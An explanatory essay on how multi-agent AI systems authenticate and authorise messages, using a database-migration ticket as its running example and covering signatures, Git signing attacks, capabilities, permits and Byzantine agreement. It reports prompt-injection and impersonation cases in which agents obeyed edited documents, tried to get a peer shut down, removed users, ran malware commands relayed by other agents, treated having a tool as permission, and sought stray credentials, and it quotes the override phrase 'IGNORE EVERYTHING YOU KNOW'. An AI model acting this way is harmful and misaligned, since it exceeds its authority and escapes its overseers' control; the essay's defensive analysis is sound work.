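Shapira and colleagues found a slower version of the same problem. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the document, Ash followed the new rules. It emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down, and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to a third agent, Jarvis,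 without being asked.

Flux could have correctly verified that the email came from Ash, but its contents would still have served the researcher's purpose. Ash had a similar problem with the document, because it agreed to one version and then obeyed another, much like an agent that deploys a migration that was changed after it was approved.

An agent deceived by an impersonator can also pass on the false message under its own name. In a test after the two-week study, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, told Ash that someone was dangerous and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking about the message. The email really was from Ash, but the impersonation had happened earlier, in a conversation the recipients couldn't see.

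Agents resist injected text in many cases. In the same study, another researcher tried to get an agent to pass on a fake system announcement with hidden instructions, first in encoded text and then in an image. The agent decoded both and refused. It also refused more than 14 variations of a request with official-looking tags. The researchers varied their methods as they went, so these cases can't be used to compute a success rate, but they show that an agent that reads hostile text will not always obey it.

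Agents that refuse hostile text still need a rule for ordinary quotations. M may well tell A in a private chat that the migration is fine, and A may then post "M: approved, deploy" to let the others know. B would see the same line from the same account if A had copied it from a web page. B can establish that A posted the line, but it needs a signal from M to establish that M approved. Until B has that signal, it should treat the comment as A's claim about what M said.

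### One service account with bylines

A service account belongs to one or more programs rather than to a person. Some teams might reasonably want all their agents to share one service account, with each agent signing its comments, as in "A: tests pass" or "B: done".

A shared workspace without authentication is much easier to run than one with a separate account for each agent. In Carlini's compiler project, giving each agent session an account would have required creating, protecting and cancelling nearly 2,000 credentials. The agents were also copies of one model with the same task and permissions, so it mattered little which of them had written a given note. Bylines are enough to find out what happened as long as the agents are honest. Separate accounts would also not prevent prompt injection, because an agent that repeats an outsider's text would still post it under its own account.

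This argument works well for notes, because a wrong note does about the same harm whichever agent wrote it, and readers can often check the contents. It is weaker for signals whose value depends on who sent them. If M also uses the service account, an approval from M looks like a comment from any agent. M therefore needs a separate account that no agent can use, even if the agents share one.

A rule that one agent must review another's work creates a similar need. If the agents share an account, the platform can't distinguish the reviewer from the author. Two accounts, one for agents that write code and one for those that review it, would be enough to enforce the rule, provided that no agent can use both. A team therefore needs separate accounts only where somebody relies on the difference between writers.

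Shared accounts also make it harder to respond when something goes wrong. If C starts posting harmful instructions, the administrator can revoke the shared credential, but that stops A and B as well. The history shows the byline on each comment, but C may have signed some of its comments "A".

A team can keep the single account and still have reliable bylines if a small program writes them instead of the agents. The program holds the only token, receives each agent's comments over a separate connection, adds that agent's name and posts the result. If C writes "M:" inside its comment, the program still puts "C:" in front of it. Readers have to trust the program, and the token must be kept from the agents, because an agent that can read it can post directly to GitHub under any byline.

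## What message authentication proves

A reliable byline lets B see which agent posted a comment on ticket 17, the database migration, but B still can't tell whether somebody has edited the comment since or copied it from an older thread. The lecture notes *Message Authentication* (2025) define message authentication as verifying that a message comes from its alleged source and that nobody has altered it. They add that it may also verify sequencing and timeliness, but many common methods don't.

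### Four separate properties

| Property | What a reader wants to know | How "M: approved, deploy" can mislead |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Origin | Which principal produced the signal? | C typed the line. |
| Integrity | Is the text unaltered? | M wrote "approved, deploy to the test server", and C deleted the last four words. |
| Freshness | Is the signal current? | M approved an earlier migration in March, and C posts that line again. |
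| Order | What came before and after it? | M approved and then posted "stop". C swaps the lines, so M seems to have lifted the stop. |

Origin and integrity usually come together, because a reader who can't rule out changes doesn't know how much of the text is M's. Freshness and order need further checks. The approval from March will pass a check of origin and integrity because it is M's own, word for word. Freshness also doesn't establish order, since B may know that two signals are both from the last minute without knowing which came first. Even if B has forty comments in the right order, it may not know that there is a forty-first.

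### Shared keys and signatures

Most of these methods start with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest or hash. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same digest. A digest alone doesn't authenticate anything, though, since C can change a comment and compute a new digest.

A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that the sender and the reader share. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, defined a widely used version:

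HMAC(K, text) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ text))

H is the hash function, and K is the key, padded with zeros to the length of the blocks H processes (often 64 bytes). The sign ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ compares them bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. The constants ipad and opad are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C, each repeated to fill a block. M hashes the key together with the text, then hashes the key together with that result, and attaches the final value as a tag. A repeats the calculation with its own copy of K and compares the tags.

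Without the second pass, the tag would be a single hash of the key and text. With common hash functions such as SHA-256, C could then use the tag of a genuine message to compute a valid tag for a longer message that begins the same way.

MACs work best between two parties. If only M and A have the key, and A receives a valid approval that it did not write, the approval must come from M. If B and C also have the key, a valid tag shows only that one of the four wrote the message, and C can approve its own migration in M's name. A separate key for each pair would prevent this, but a team of 30 would need 435 keys, and M would have to attach 29 tags to every approval. B also couldn't use its tag to prove M's approval to anyone else, because B has the key and could have made the tag itself.

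A digital signature avoids these problems by using two keys. M computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, explains that a recipient can therefore show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed. Agents can check signatures on stored data as well as messages in transit, so an agent that joins the project next month can still verify M's approval.

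A reader also has to know that the public key is M's. Otherwise, as NIST puts it, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. C could create a key pair and save the public half in the repository as `keys/M.pub`. A careless reader might then overlook the warning that the key isn't trusted. In an example from Git's documentation, the program reports a "Good signature" with a name and email address before warning that "This key is not certified with a trusted signature!" The list of genuine keys should therefore be kept where the agents can't change it.

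### A signed claim on ticket 17

If A signed only the words "claiming this", C could reuse the signed line in another context. To prevent this, A has to sign the context along with the claim.

| Field | Value | What C can do without it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Signer | A | Post the record under M's name. A reader that accepts any key on the list will believe that M claimed the ticket. |
| Workspace | The project's main repository | Copy the claim to another repository that also has a ticket 17. |
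| Task | Ticket 17 | Attach the claim to ticket 18, so that nobody works on it. |
| Action | Claim | Present the record as A's completion mark. |
| Version read | Version 8 of the ticket | Pass the claim off as covering a ticket that M has since rewritten. |
| Fencing token | 33 | Post the claim again after A has given up early and B has taken over with token 34. Readers can't tell whose lease is newer. |
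| Expiry | 10:10 | Keep a crashed agent's claim alive for weeks by posting it again. |
| Sequence number | A's record 5 | Show A's claim after A's withdrawal (record 6), as if A had claimed the ticket again. |
| Hash of the previous record | `7d1e…` | Remove M's "stop" from just before the claim. A's own numbers still run without a gap. |

An approval needs the same fields, and the version is the most important of them. M's approval on Monday would have contained the hash of Monday's migration, so A would have noticed that Tuesday's version was different.

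The signed text also needs an unambiguous format. If a harness joined the values without a separator, task 17, version 8 and task 1, version 78 would both become "178", and C could use A's signature for task 17 to claim task 1.

The sequence number and the fencing token work only if the reader knows the highest number seen so far. To refuse record 5 after record 6, B has to know that record 6 exists. A newly started agent remembers nothing, so the harness or the platform has to store these numbers. A reader can avoid relying on stored numbers by choosing a random value, called a nonce, and asking the signer to include it in the record, since no older record can contain it. But the signer has to be available to answer, so a nonce is of little use for a note that an agent leaves for a later agent.

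### What a hash chain reveals

In a hash chain, every record contains the hash of the previous record. Suppose ticket 17 has four signed records: A's claim, A's completion mark, M's approval and M's stop.

| What C does | What a reader finds |
| :- | :- |
| Changes A's completion mark | A's signature fails, and the hash in the approval no longer matches. |
| Removes the approval | The stop contains the hash of a missing record. |
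| Swaps the approval and the stop | Neither contains the hash of the record now before it. |
| Removes the stop | Nothing is wrong. The other three records form a complete chain. |

The chain can't reveal that the last record was removed, because no later record refers to it. This is a serious gap when that record is a stop, since agents carry on if they don't find one. An agent that has already read the stop can keep its hash and notice if the record disappears. An agent reading the thread for the first time has to get the newest hash from a source C doesn't control, such as a server that regularly signs the latest hash together with the time.

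The signatures are necessary too. Without them, C could change a record and recompute every hash after it, and only readers who had kept a later hash would notice. Neither hashes nor signatures can show that a record is true, so B can still sign a "done" record for unfinished work.

A chain also allows a new race condition. A and B may both read the fourth record and each sign a fifth to follow it. The platform has to use a version-checked write to accept only one, and the agent whose record was rejected has to sign it again with the new hash.

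### What a signed Git commit covers

Every Git commit contains the hash of its parent, so the history is a hash chain. Developers can also sign a commit, and the signature covers the snapshot of all the files, the parent, the author, the committer and the message. If M signs the commit that contains the migration, C can't alter a line of that commit or any earlier one without invalidating the signature.

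But the signature doesn't cover where the commit belongs or what M wants done with it. *Signed git pushes* gives the example of a developer who writes dangerous test code, signs it and pushes it to a branch named `dangerous-do-not-use`. Somebody else can move the commit to a production branch, where the signature is still valid. Git's remedy is the push certificate, in which the developer signs a statement of which branch, repository and server the commits should go to. The certificate also contains a nonce from the server, so nobody can reuse it later. Most public hosting services have not turned the feature on.

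Git doesn't sign branches either. A branch is a small file that contains the hash of its newest commit. Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues showed in *On omitting commits and committing omissions* that an attacker can change this file with a text editor. Pointing the branch to an older commit hides the latest changes, such as a security fix, just as truncation hides the latest records of a log. Pointing it to a commit on another branch can put untested code into production. Every commit the victim receives still has a valid signature. The attacks worked against an ordinary Git server, GitHub and GitLab.

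Tags, which mark releases, are pointers too. According to *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026), about 23,000 repositories were using the tool `tj-actions/changed-files` in March 2025, when an attacker used a leaked access token to redirect almost every one of its tags to a single malicious commit.

gittuf, a system that Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, describe, records every change to a branch or tag in a signed hash chain inside the repository. Users can then detect it if the hosting service drops or reorders entries. In tests on large projects, the log added less than 4% to storage, and checking a push took under 0.59 seconds.

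gittuf doesn't try to stop a server from presenting an old state of the whole repository, log included. Yelgundhalli and colleagues argue that developers would notice, because they also communicate in other ways. That is reasonable for people, but the agents in Carlini's compiler project had no other way to communicate. A server could have kept showing them last week's repository without anything in it looking wrong.

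gittuf itself once had a freshness problem. Its rules about who may change what are also signed, and it checked that each new set of rules had enough valid signatures from the current key holders. Mondoo, a security company, describes how an attacker who could write to the log was able to put an old set of rules back into force. The old signatures were genuine, so the check passed. A version number that had to rise with every change would have exposed the trick.

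A signature also helps only if readers require one. In 2021, somebody pushed two unsigned commits to the server of the programming language PHP under the names of two of its developers. The project did not require signatures. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 60 open-source repositories and found that only 10% of commits were verified. Where most commits are unsigned, another unsigned one raises no suspicion. Optional signatures, as in Sarkar's issue tracker grite, have the same weakness.

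Ginesin (2026), in *Git Hash Chain Malleability*, showed that one signed commit can have several valid hashes, which is a problem for anyone who identifies signed commits by their hash. The signature doesn't cover itself, but Git includes it when computing the commit's hash. In the signature scheme ECDSA, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), and anyone can turn it into the equally valid (r, n − s), where n is a public constant. The files and the message stay the same, but the hash changes, and GitHub marks both commits as "Verified".

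C can't use this to put different files under a hash that M has approved. But if M tells agents not to deploy the commit with a certain hash, C can offer them another commit with the same files and a valid signature but a different hash. M can therefore safely identify a commit by its hash when approving it, but should use the hash of the files when banning it.

### Protecting the channel instead

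Most teams don't sign their comments but protect the channel the comments pass through, for example with TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses. When A posts a comment over TLS, nobody on the network can alter it on the way to the platform. TLS doesn't protect the comment once it is stored there, so if somebody edits it before B reads it, B receives the edited text over a secure connection.

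| Protection | What a reader can conclude | Where it ends |
| :- | :- | :- |
| TLS | Nobody altered the text between this computer and the server. | At the server |
| File ownership | Only programs with permission could have written the file. | When somebody copies the file elsewhere, or the agents run as one user |
| Local socket | The message came from a program that could open the connection. | When the receiving program has read it |
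| Platform account | The platform accepted the text from this account. | At anyone who can use the account or change the platform's records |
| Signature on the record | Somebody with the private key signed this exact text. | At anyone who can use the key |

*Cross-Session Messaging in Claude Code* describes how, in 2026, Claude Code began to give each session a local socket, a connection point for programs on the same computer. The socket's permissions admit only the user who runs the session, so the operating system keeps other users out without any signature. It doesn't separate that user's own programs from one another. When a command that a session started sends the session a message, Claude Code therefore also checks for evidence that the sender is the session's child process, or for a secret token that Claude Code gave to the command.

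Channel protection is often enough. If everyone reads ticket 17 directly on the platform and trusts its administrators, the account name establishes who wrote a comment, and the edit history may show changes. A signature is more useful when records move between systems, or when an attacker might control the platform. In 2018, an attacker took over the GitHub organisation of Gentoo, a version of Linux, with an administrator's reused password, removed the developers and pushed code meant to delete files. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* points out that the role the attacker had taken over also controlled GitHub's branch protection.

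### Who can use the keys

A signature on A's claim is good evidence that A made it only if nobody else can use A's private key. This is the hardest condition to meet when agents share a computer, because operating systems mainly protect one user's files from other users. If A, B and C all run as the same user and A's key is in a file, C can read it with a single command. A valid signature from A then proves only that some agent on the team made it, which a MAC with a shared key would also prove. Readers may be worse off than with the MAC, because they believe the signature identifies A. Each agent needs its own user account or container, with no access to the others' keys.

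The model shouldn't have the key either. Anything in its context window may end up in a log or a comment, and a hostile web page can include instructions to reveal it. The harness should do the signing. But if the model can run commands with the harness's permissions, it can still open the key file. It is safer to put the signing code in a small program that runs as a different user. The harness sends this program a record and gets a signature back.

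That program and the harness should fill in as many fields as possible. They can supply the connected agent's identity, its workspace, its next sequence number and the version of the ticket it fetched. The model then chooses only the task and the action. If the model could write the whole record, an injected instruction could lead it to record that it had read version 9 when it had fetched only version 8, and the false record would get a valid signature.

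Managing keys need not be a large job for one team. With a signing program that outlived their sessions, Carlini's 16 agents would have needed only one key each, not one per session. Leaked keys are harder to handle. The administrator can take a key off the list, but a thief can still sign a backdated record with it. A hash chain helps because it can show that a record was added before the leak, provided that somebody kept a hash from that time. According to Ginesin, GitHub still marks a commit as "Verified" after its owner has revoked the key.

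### Comparing copies instead of signing

In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) argue against giving every agent a key. They consider agents that communicate through outside gateways, which decrypt each message before passing it on and could therefore alter it. Signatures would reveal any change, but somebody would have to issue, store and replace keys across many independently run systems, and agents tend to leak what is in their context.

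MIRROR instead sends the same message by several routes, such as different gateways or message services, and accepts it only if more than half of the routes report the same hash. With five routes, three carry the full message and two carry only its hash. If an attacker controls two routes, the other three report the true hash, and at least one of them carries the full message, so the receiver can recover the text. The attacker can compute a correct hash for an altered message, but the receiver will reject it because at most two routes will report that hash.

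In tests on programming tasks and multiple-choice questions, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled fewer than half of the routes. In the test that varied the number of compromised routes, the attack success rate jumped from 0% with two to 100% with three. Lun and colleagues note that this jump follows from the voting rule, so it mainly confirms that their program works as designed. MIRROR needed no extra calls to a language model, but it sends more data and has to wait for several routes, a delay the researchers did not measure.

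Asking a language model whether a message looks suspicious is a poor alternative. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a model doing this missed most altered messages. Lun and colleagues' judge model caught nearly all attacks in their main comparison but blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs in some settings. In a separate test, it used 35 times as many tokens as MIRROR.

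MIRROR's guarantee depends on the routes failing independently. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of five independent routes, the chance of compromising at least three is about 0.9%. If all five run through one provider, compromising that provider is enough, so the chance is 10%. Lun and colleagues therefore advise that no single provider should carry a majority of the routes. Their experiments did not test whether real routes are independent, because all the simulated routes shared one backend.

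MIRROR also assumes that the sender and the receiver are honest. A compromised agent can send the same lie by every route. The vote doesn't identify the sender, so unless the routes check who is using them, C could send "M: approved, deploy" five times and win unanimously. To prevent replay, the message needs a sequence number and a time, as a signed record does.

Lun and colleagues acknowledge that signatures give stronger guarantees and are the better choice where a key management system already exists. Their point about leaks is also much weaker if a separate program holds the keys. Managing keys is a real burden when agents belong to many organisations, but a team with one repository can maintain its own list. Such a team would also gain little from extra routes, because they would all lead to the same server, and whoever controlled that server could change ticket 17 for everyone.

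## A verified sender and a permitted action

Suppose that a separate program guards every agent's key, and A receives a signed message from B about ticket 17: "M approved this, deploy". A's harness checks the signature and finds it valid. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. B signed the message.
2. B is one of our agents.
3. So A should do what the message asks.

The third step follows from the first two only if B's requests are always correct and B has the right to make them.

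| What went wrong | Example | Would a list of who may order what catch it? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Somebody misled B. | B read "M approved this" in a comment that C wrote. | Only if B may not order deployments |
| B made a mistake. | B read M's approval of ticket 16 and took it for ticket 17. | Only if B may not order deployments |
| B has no right to order the action. | Only M may order a deployment, but B orders one anyway. | Yes |

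Authentication establishes who sent a signal, and authorisation determines whether that sender may cause the requested action. In all three rows, authentication correctly identifies B as the sender.

Authorisation doesn't detect that somebody has misled B, either. It stops the deployment in the first two rows only if B lacks the right to order one. Otherwise, B's mistaken order passes both checks, so it matters what each agent may order.

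### The confused deputy

Hardy described a related problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let customers use its compiler. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

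The compiler was the deputy. It followed the customer's instructions using authority the company had given it, and the operating system checked only that authority.

A is in the same position when B relays "M approved this". Suppose M has given the right to deploy to A's account but not to B's or C's. C tells B that M has approved the migration. B believes this and passes it on to A in a signed message. A verifies the signature and asks the platform to deploy, and the platform confirms that A may do so. Every check gave a correct result, but C has caused a deployment it had no right to order.

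Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to something that also carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for an output file instead of typing a name, and nobody could hand over a capability for the billing file without having one. On ticket 17, B would have to pass on M's approval in a form the platform can check. B has only C's word, so the deployment would fail.

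The platform could instead limit A to what both A and the agent it is acting for may do. For a request that passes through n principals with permissions P₁ to Pₙ, the permitted actions are those in

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

If A may read, edit and deploy, and B may only read and edit, then A can't deploy on B's behalf. Adding another agent to the chain never adds a permission. But the platform has to identify whose request A is carrying out, which is hard when A has read forty comments before acting. If the platform treated the author of every comment as a requester, one comment from a stranger could leave A unable to do anything.

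### A label made of text

The harness can verify a signature, but the model receives only the result, as text. If the harness puts "Verified message from M" above a genuine approval, C can type the same words in an ordinary comment, and the two passages will look alike to the model.

A careful harness can remove such imitations, or mark genuine messages with a random code that C can't guess. But the model still has to detect that the code is missing, and no program forces it to act on that. Chat models receive system instructions, user requests and tool results in separate turns, which have the same limitation. Developers train models to give these turns different weight, but no access check enforces the difference.

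Claude Code's mailbox shows how a message can contain several claims about its sender. In the February 2026 entry that nwyin published, the `text` field contained a nested record whose `assignedBy` field also named "team-lead". A harness that verified the outer `from` field would still pass on whatever the sender had written in `assignedBy`.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes claims of this kind. The researchers gave teams of four agents harmful requests with an added phrase such as "As requested by the admin", which falsely attributed the request to somebody in authority. These impersonations made up 50 of the benchmark's 300 attacks. The researchers tested ten models and concluded that the teams were highly vulnerable to the six types of attack taken together. The added phrase proves nothing about who is asking, so an ideal agent would respond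 as if the phrase were absent.

### Eighteen models and a request from a peer

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (July 2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether models would run a command that installed malware and gave an attacker remote control of the computer. They delivered the command in three ways.

| How the command reached the agent | Models that ran it at least once |
| :- | -: |
| In the user's prompt | 17 of 18 |
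| In hidden text in a document that the agent looked up | 15 of 18 |
| In a request from another agent, which had read the document | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had refused the command in the hidden text, and Llama 4 had also refused it from the user. All three ran it when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents and apply weaker safety rules to them than to people.

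Each model faced six versions of the attack, up to three times each. It counted as vulnerable if one of those up to 18 tries succeeded, so the figures don't mean that the models always obeyed. But the number of tries doesn't fully explain the result, because one of the six versions worked on every model when a peer sent it.

The explanation is less certain than the result. The researchers say they isolated trust between agents, but the experiment also changed two other things. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out instructions from other agents, so it may have been obeying its operator rather than trusting a peer. It also received a bare command, whereas in the other two settings the command came with phrases such as "IGNORE EVERYTHING YOU KNOW", which may have helped some models recognise an attack. A cleaner test would give the same agent the same bare command and change only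 the stated sender.

All 18 models are more than a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. More recent evidence is mixed. In the 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, agents refused many requests with official-looking tags, but one accepted a copied display name as proof that the sender was its owner.

Lupinacci and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash without a full command line. Each agent had only a tool for `ping`, a program that checks whether another computer responds. When a peer sent the malicious command, all three models picked out the computer's address and ignored the rest. When the command came from a user or a document, the models added it after the address, separated by a semicolon, and the tool ran both the ping and the command.

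The tool was therefore less restricted than it looked. A version that accepted only a valid address would have rejected the semicolon no matter who sent it. The researchers then replaced `ping` with `find`, which searches for files but can also run commands on them. With that tool, all three models ran the attacker's command even when a peer sent it.

In the test with the user's prompt, five models identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues call this flaw "capability implies permission", meaning that the models treated having a tool as permission to use it. Restricting the tool so that it couldn't run the command would have stopped these five models, but better detection of suspicious messages would not have.

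### How Claude Code's rules changed

In the version of Claude Code that nwyin examined in February 2026, each agent checked its own mailbox file at intervals, and the harness added new messages to the conversation as though a user had sent them. An instruction from a teammate therefore appeared in the same place as one from the user. Part of nwyin's analysis came from Claude's reading of the program, so this detail is less certain than the contents of the files.

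By October 2026, the rules were much stricter. Anthropic now tells the recipient that a message comes from another session, and states that a teammate can't approve a permission prompt or give consent for the user. A teammate that has been refused an action can't ask another teammate to do it instead.

Auto mode adds further checks through a classifier that does much of what permission prompts would otherwise do. The classifier reviews each message between agents before delivery and can block it. If one agent reports that the user has approved something, the classifier treats the report as untrusted input. B's "M approved this" should be treated the same way.

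Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* sets out similar rules for sessions that a user starts separately. The harness enforces some of these rules, while others rely on the model to follow instructions.

| Rule for messages between sessions | What it relies on |
| :- | :- |
| A message can't answer a permission prompt. | The harness |
| A Claude Code command in a message, such as `/compact`, doesn't run. | The harness, which delivers it as plain text |
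| An action still needs the receiving session's permission. | The harness |
| A session doesn't change its configuration because another one asked. | The receiving model |
| A session doesn't ask another to do something that its own permissions block. | The sending model |

The last two rules are useful, but a model misled by an attacker may break them. The only defence left is then the permission prompt, which users can switch off.

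As a partial safeguard, when a Claude Code session runs without permission prompts, the harness by default holds incoming messages until the user approves them. It makes an exception when the sender identifies itself as also running without prompts. Two such sessions can therefore exchange instructions and act on them without anyone checking the messages or the actions. The user chose to run both sessions without prompts, but may not have expected that one could direct the other.

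Plan approval is now automatic. The February version had a message type that let the lead approve a teammate's plan or reject it with feedback. The approval a teammate now receives is genuine, but it isn't evidence that anyone considered the plan sound. This does little harm while permission prompts are on, but if they are off, nobody reviews the plan or the edits.

### A permit for one migration

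A safer design doesn't depend on how the model interprets a message. A deployment program holds the only password for the live database, and it runs a migration only when it receives a valid permit. For ticket 17, this could work as follows:

1. M reads the migration and approves it on a page that the agents can't use.
2. An approval service issues a signed permit. It allows A to run the migration with the hash `9c4f…` on the live database, once, before 15:00.
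3. A's harness sends the permit to the deployment program and uses A's key to prove that A is the agent named in it.
4. The deployment program checks the signature, the agent, the action, the hash, the time and whether anyone has used the permit before. It then runs the migration or refuses.

B's message may still lead A's model to try to deploy, but the deployment program refuses because A has no permit. If A does have a permit and two copies of A send it at the same moment, both requests could succeed unless the program checks the permit and marks it as used in a single atomic step.

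The standards for such permits largely exist, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by NIST, the US standards agency. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. Many users instead share their own passwords with agents, or give them a permanent key that works for anyone who has a copy. NIST wants credentials to be short-lived, limited to what the task needs and usable only with the intended service. The OAuth 2.0 protocol can issue such credentials, and its DPoP extension makes the sender prove that it holds a matching private key, so a stolen credential is useless without that key.

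Permissions should also narrow when one agent delegates to another. Suppose A may read and change the `customers` table on a test database until 15:00, and it wants a helper to list the table's columns. A can issue the helper a permit to read the table's structure until 14:10. If a hidden instruction then misleads the helper, the helper can't change the table, even though A could. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry such limits along a chain of people and agents.

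All this depends on the agents having no other route to the database. The separate accounts or containers that protect the agents' keys also keep the agents away from a developer's own files and passwords. But NIST warns that agents may look for forgotten credentials to get access they lack. If A finds the database password in an old configuration file, it can deploy without using the deployment program. Somebody therefore has to remove old passwords from places the agents can read.

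NIST has not yet turned this advice into a tested design for agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked for comments on questions including how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action and how it should act on somebody else's behalf. The proposal covers agents inside an organisation and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would help a company's private repository more than a public one.

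Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts over 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. But in November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, was still asking for feedback. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed a summary of the comments and a resource hub, but not the practice guide that Booth and colleagues had planned, which was to include worked examples from NIST's laboratories.

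### Does this slow agents down?

Agents are useful partly because they can work for hours without supervision, which they can't do if a person has to approve every step. If 30 agents each take 20 restricted actions a day, and M spends one minute on each, M needs ten hours a day for approvals and would probably stop reading the requests.

NIST compares overused approval requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to somebody's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. Agents that ask too often can train their users to do the same. An approval given this way still has M's name on it, but it no longer shows that M agreed to anything in particular. More approval requests can therefore make a system less safe as well as slower.

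The answer is to ask M less often and let a program do most of the checking. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions before the agent starts. For ticket 17, M might allow A until Friday to read the repository, edit files in the `migrations/` folder and run tests on a copy of the database. A program can compare each action with this list in a fraction of a second. Running the migration on the live database isn't on the list, so it needs a separate permit. If only one restricted action in a hundred needs M's attention, the 600 daily requests fall to six, and M has time to read them.

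These numbers are illustrative, and NIST gives no measurements of how much time flight plans save. The saving depends on how well M can predict what the agents will need. A migration is fairly predictable, but an agent looking for the cause of a crash may need a log file or a service that nobody thought of, and then it has to stop and ask. M could avoid these interruptions by approving a very broad plan, but that would bring back the problem that the plan was meant to solve. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

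A reasonable compromise is to allow actions that are easy to undo and require permission for the rest. A can edit files on its own branch without asking, because M can discard the branch. Changing the live database should require permission, because waiting a few minutes does much less harm than losing a column of customer data.

Even a sensible plan can allow harmful combinations of actions. Suppose A may read customer records to test the migration and may post comments on the ticket. If a hidden instruction leads A to copy customers' addresses into a public comment, both actions are on the list, so a program that checks them one at a time will allow them. To prevent this, the program would have to track where the comment's text came from, or M would have to give the two permissions to different agents.

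## Byzantine agreement and what signatures change

Permissions limit what one agent can do, but some decisions have to be the same for several agents. Suppose the database in ticket 17 has copies in several regions, and a different agent manages each one. If some agents run the migration and others don't, the copies will no longer match. The agents need a way to reach the same decision even if one of them lies, gets confused or follows an attacker's instructions. Computer scientists call this Byzantine agreement.

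### Two versions of the problem

In the theory, there are n participants, at most f of them have Byzantine faults, and nobody knows which ones. We call any faulty participant a liar, even one that is only confused.

In **broadcast**, one participant gives a value to the others, as when A tells everyone to deploy or to hold. In **consensus**, every participant starts with its own value, such as its own opinion on whether the migration is ready. A solution to either needs three properties:

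- **Agreement:** All honest participants decide on the same value.
- **Validity:** In broadcast, if the sender is honest, the others decide on the sender's value. In consensus, if all honest participants start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- **Termination:** Every honest participant eventually decides.

Without the validity condition, the problem would be trivial because the agents could always choose to hold. Even with validity, the agents can agree on a wrong decision. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that a faulty input device may provide meaningless values, and that a solution only ensures that everyone uses the same ones.

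### Three agents and one liar

Suppose A sends the order, and B and C then tell each other what they received. C hears "hold" from A, and B reports that A said "deploy". There are two possible explanations:

| Who is lying | What A told B | What C has to do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| B | "Hold" | Hold, because A is honest |
| A | "Deploy" | The same as B |

C can't tell these cases apart, so it has to hold in both. But if A is the liar, B has received "deploy" from A and a report from C that A said "hold". By the same reasoning, B has to deploy while C holds, so they fail to agree.

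Lamport and colleagues give this argument but tell readers to be very suspicious of it, because informal reasoning about this kind of problem so often goes wrong. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proves that B and C can't expose A by exchanging more messages, even with unlimited rounds.

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt later introduced a shorter style of proof, which *Byzantine agreement with homonyms* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2013) also uses. Suppose some method lets three agents cope with one liar. Take two copies of each agent's program and connect the six in a ring, in the order A₁, B₁, C₁, A₂, B₂, C₂. Each program has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, so it runs as usual. Give A₁ the order "deploy" and A₂ the order "hold".

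- A₁ and B₁ can't distinguish the ring from a team in which they are honest and a lying C imitates the other four programs. B₁ therefore has to deploy.
- C₁ and A₂ can't distinguish it from a team with a lying B. C₁ therefore has to hold.
- B₁ and C₁ can't distinguish it from a team with a lying A. They therefore have to make the same decision, which contradicts the other two results.

### From three agents to 3f + 1

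The same limit applies to larger teams. Suppose six agents could reach agreement despite two liars. Three agents could then each run two of the six programs, and a single liar among the three would control only two programs. The three agents could therefore reach agreement despite one liar, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues use this argument to rule out every team of n ≥ 3 agents with f liars where n ≤ 3f, so tolerating f liars requires at least 3f + 1 agents.

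Four agents can reach agreement even if one of them lies. A sends its order to B, C and D, and each of them tells the other two what it received. Each then has three reports and follows the majority, or holds if there is none. If A is honest and B lies, C still has two correct reports, the order it received from A and D's report of the same order. If A lies, the other three are honest and all have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

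To handle more liars, Lamport and colleagues repeat this relaying in further rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. With ten agents, three of them liars, a single order takes 3,024 messages in the last round alone. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, later found methods in which the number of messages grows much more slowly.

Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, such as getting everyone to act within ten minutes of one another, requires as many agents as exact agreement.

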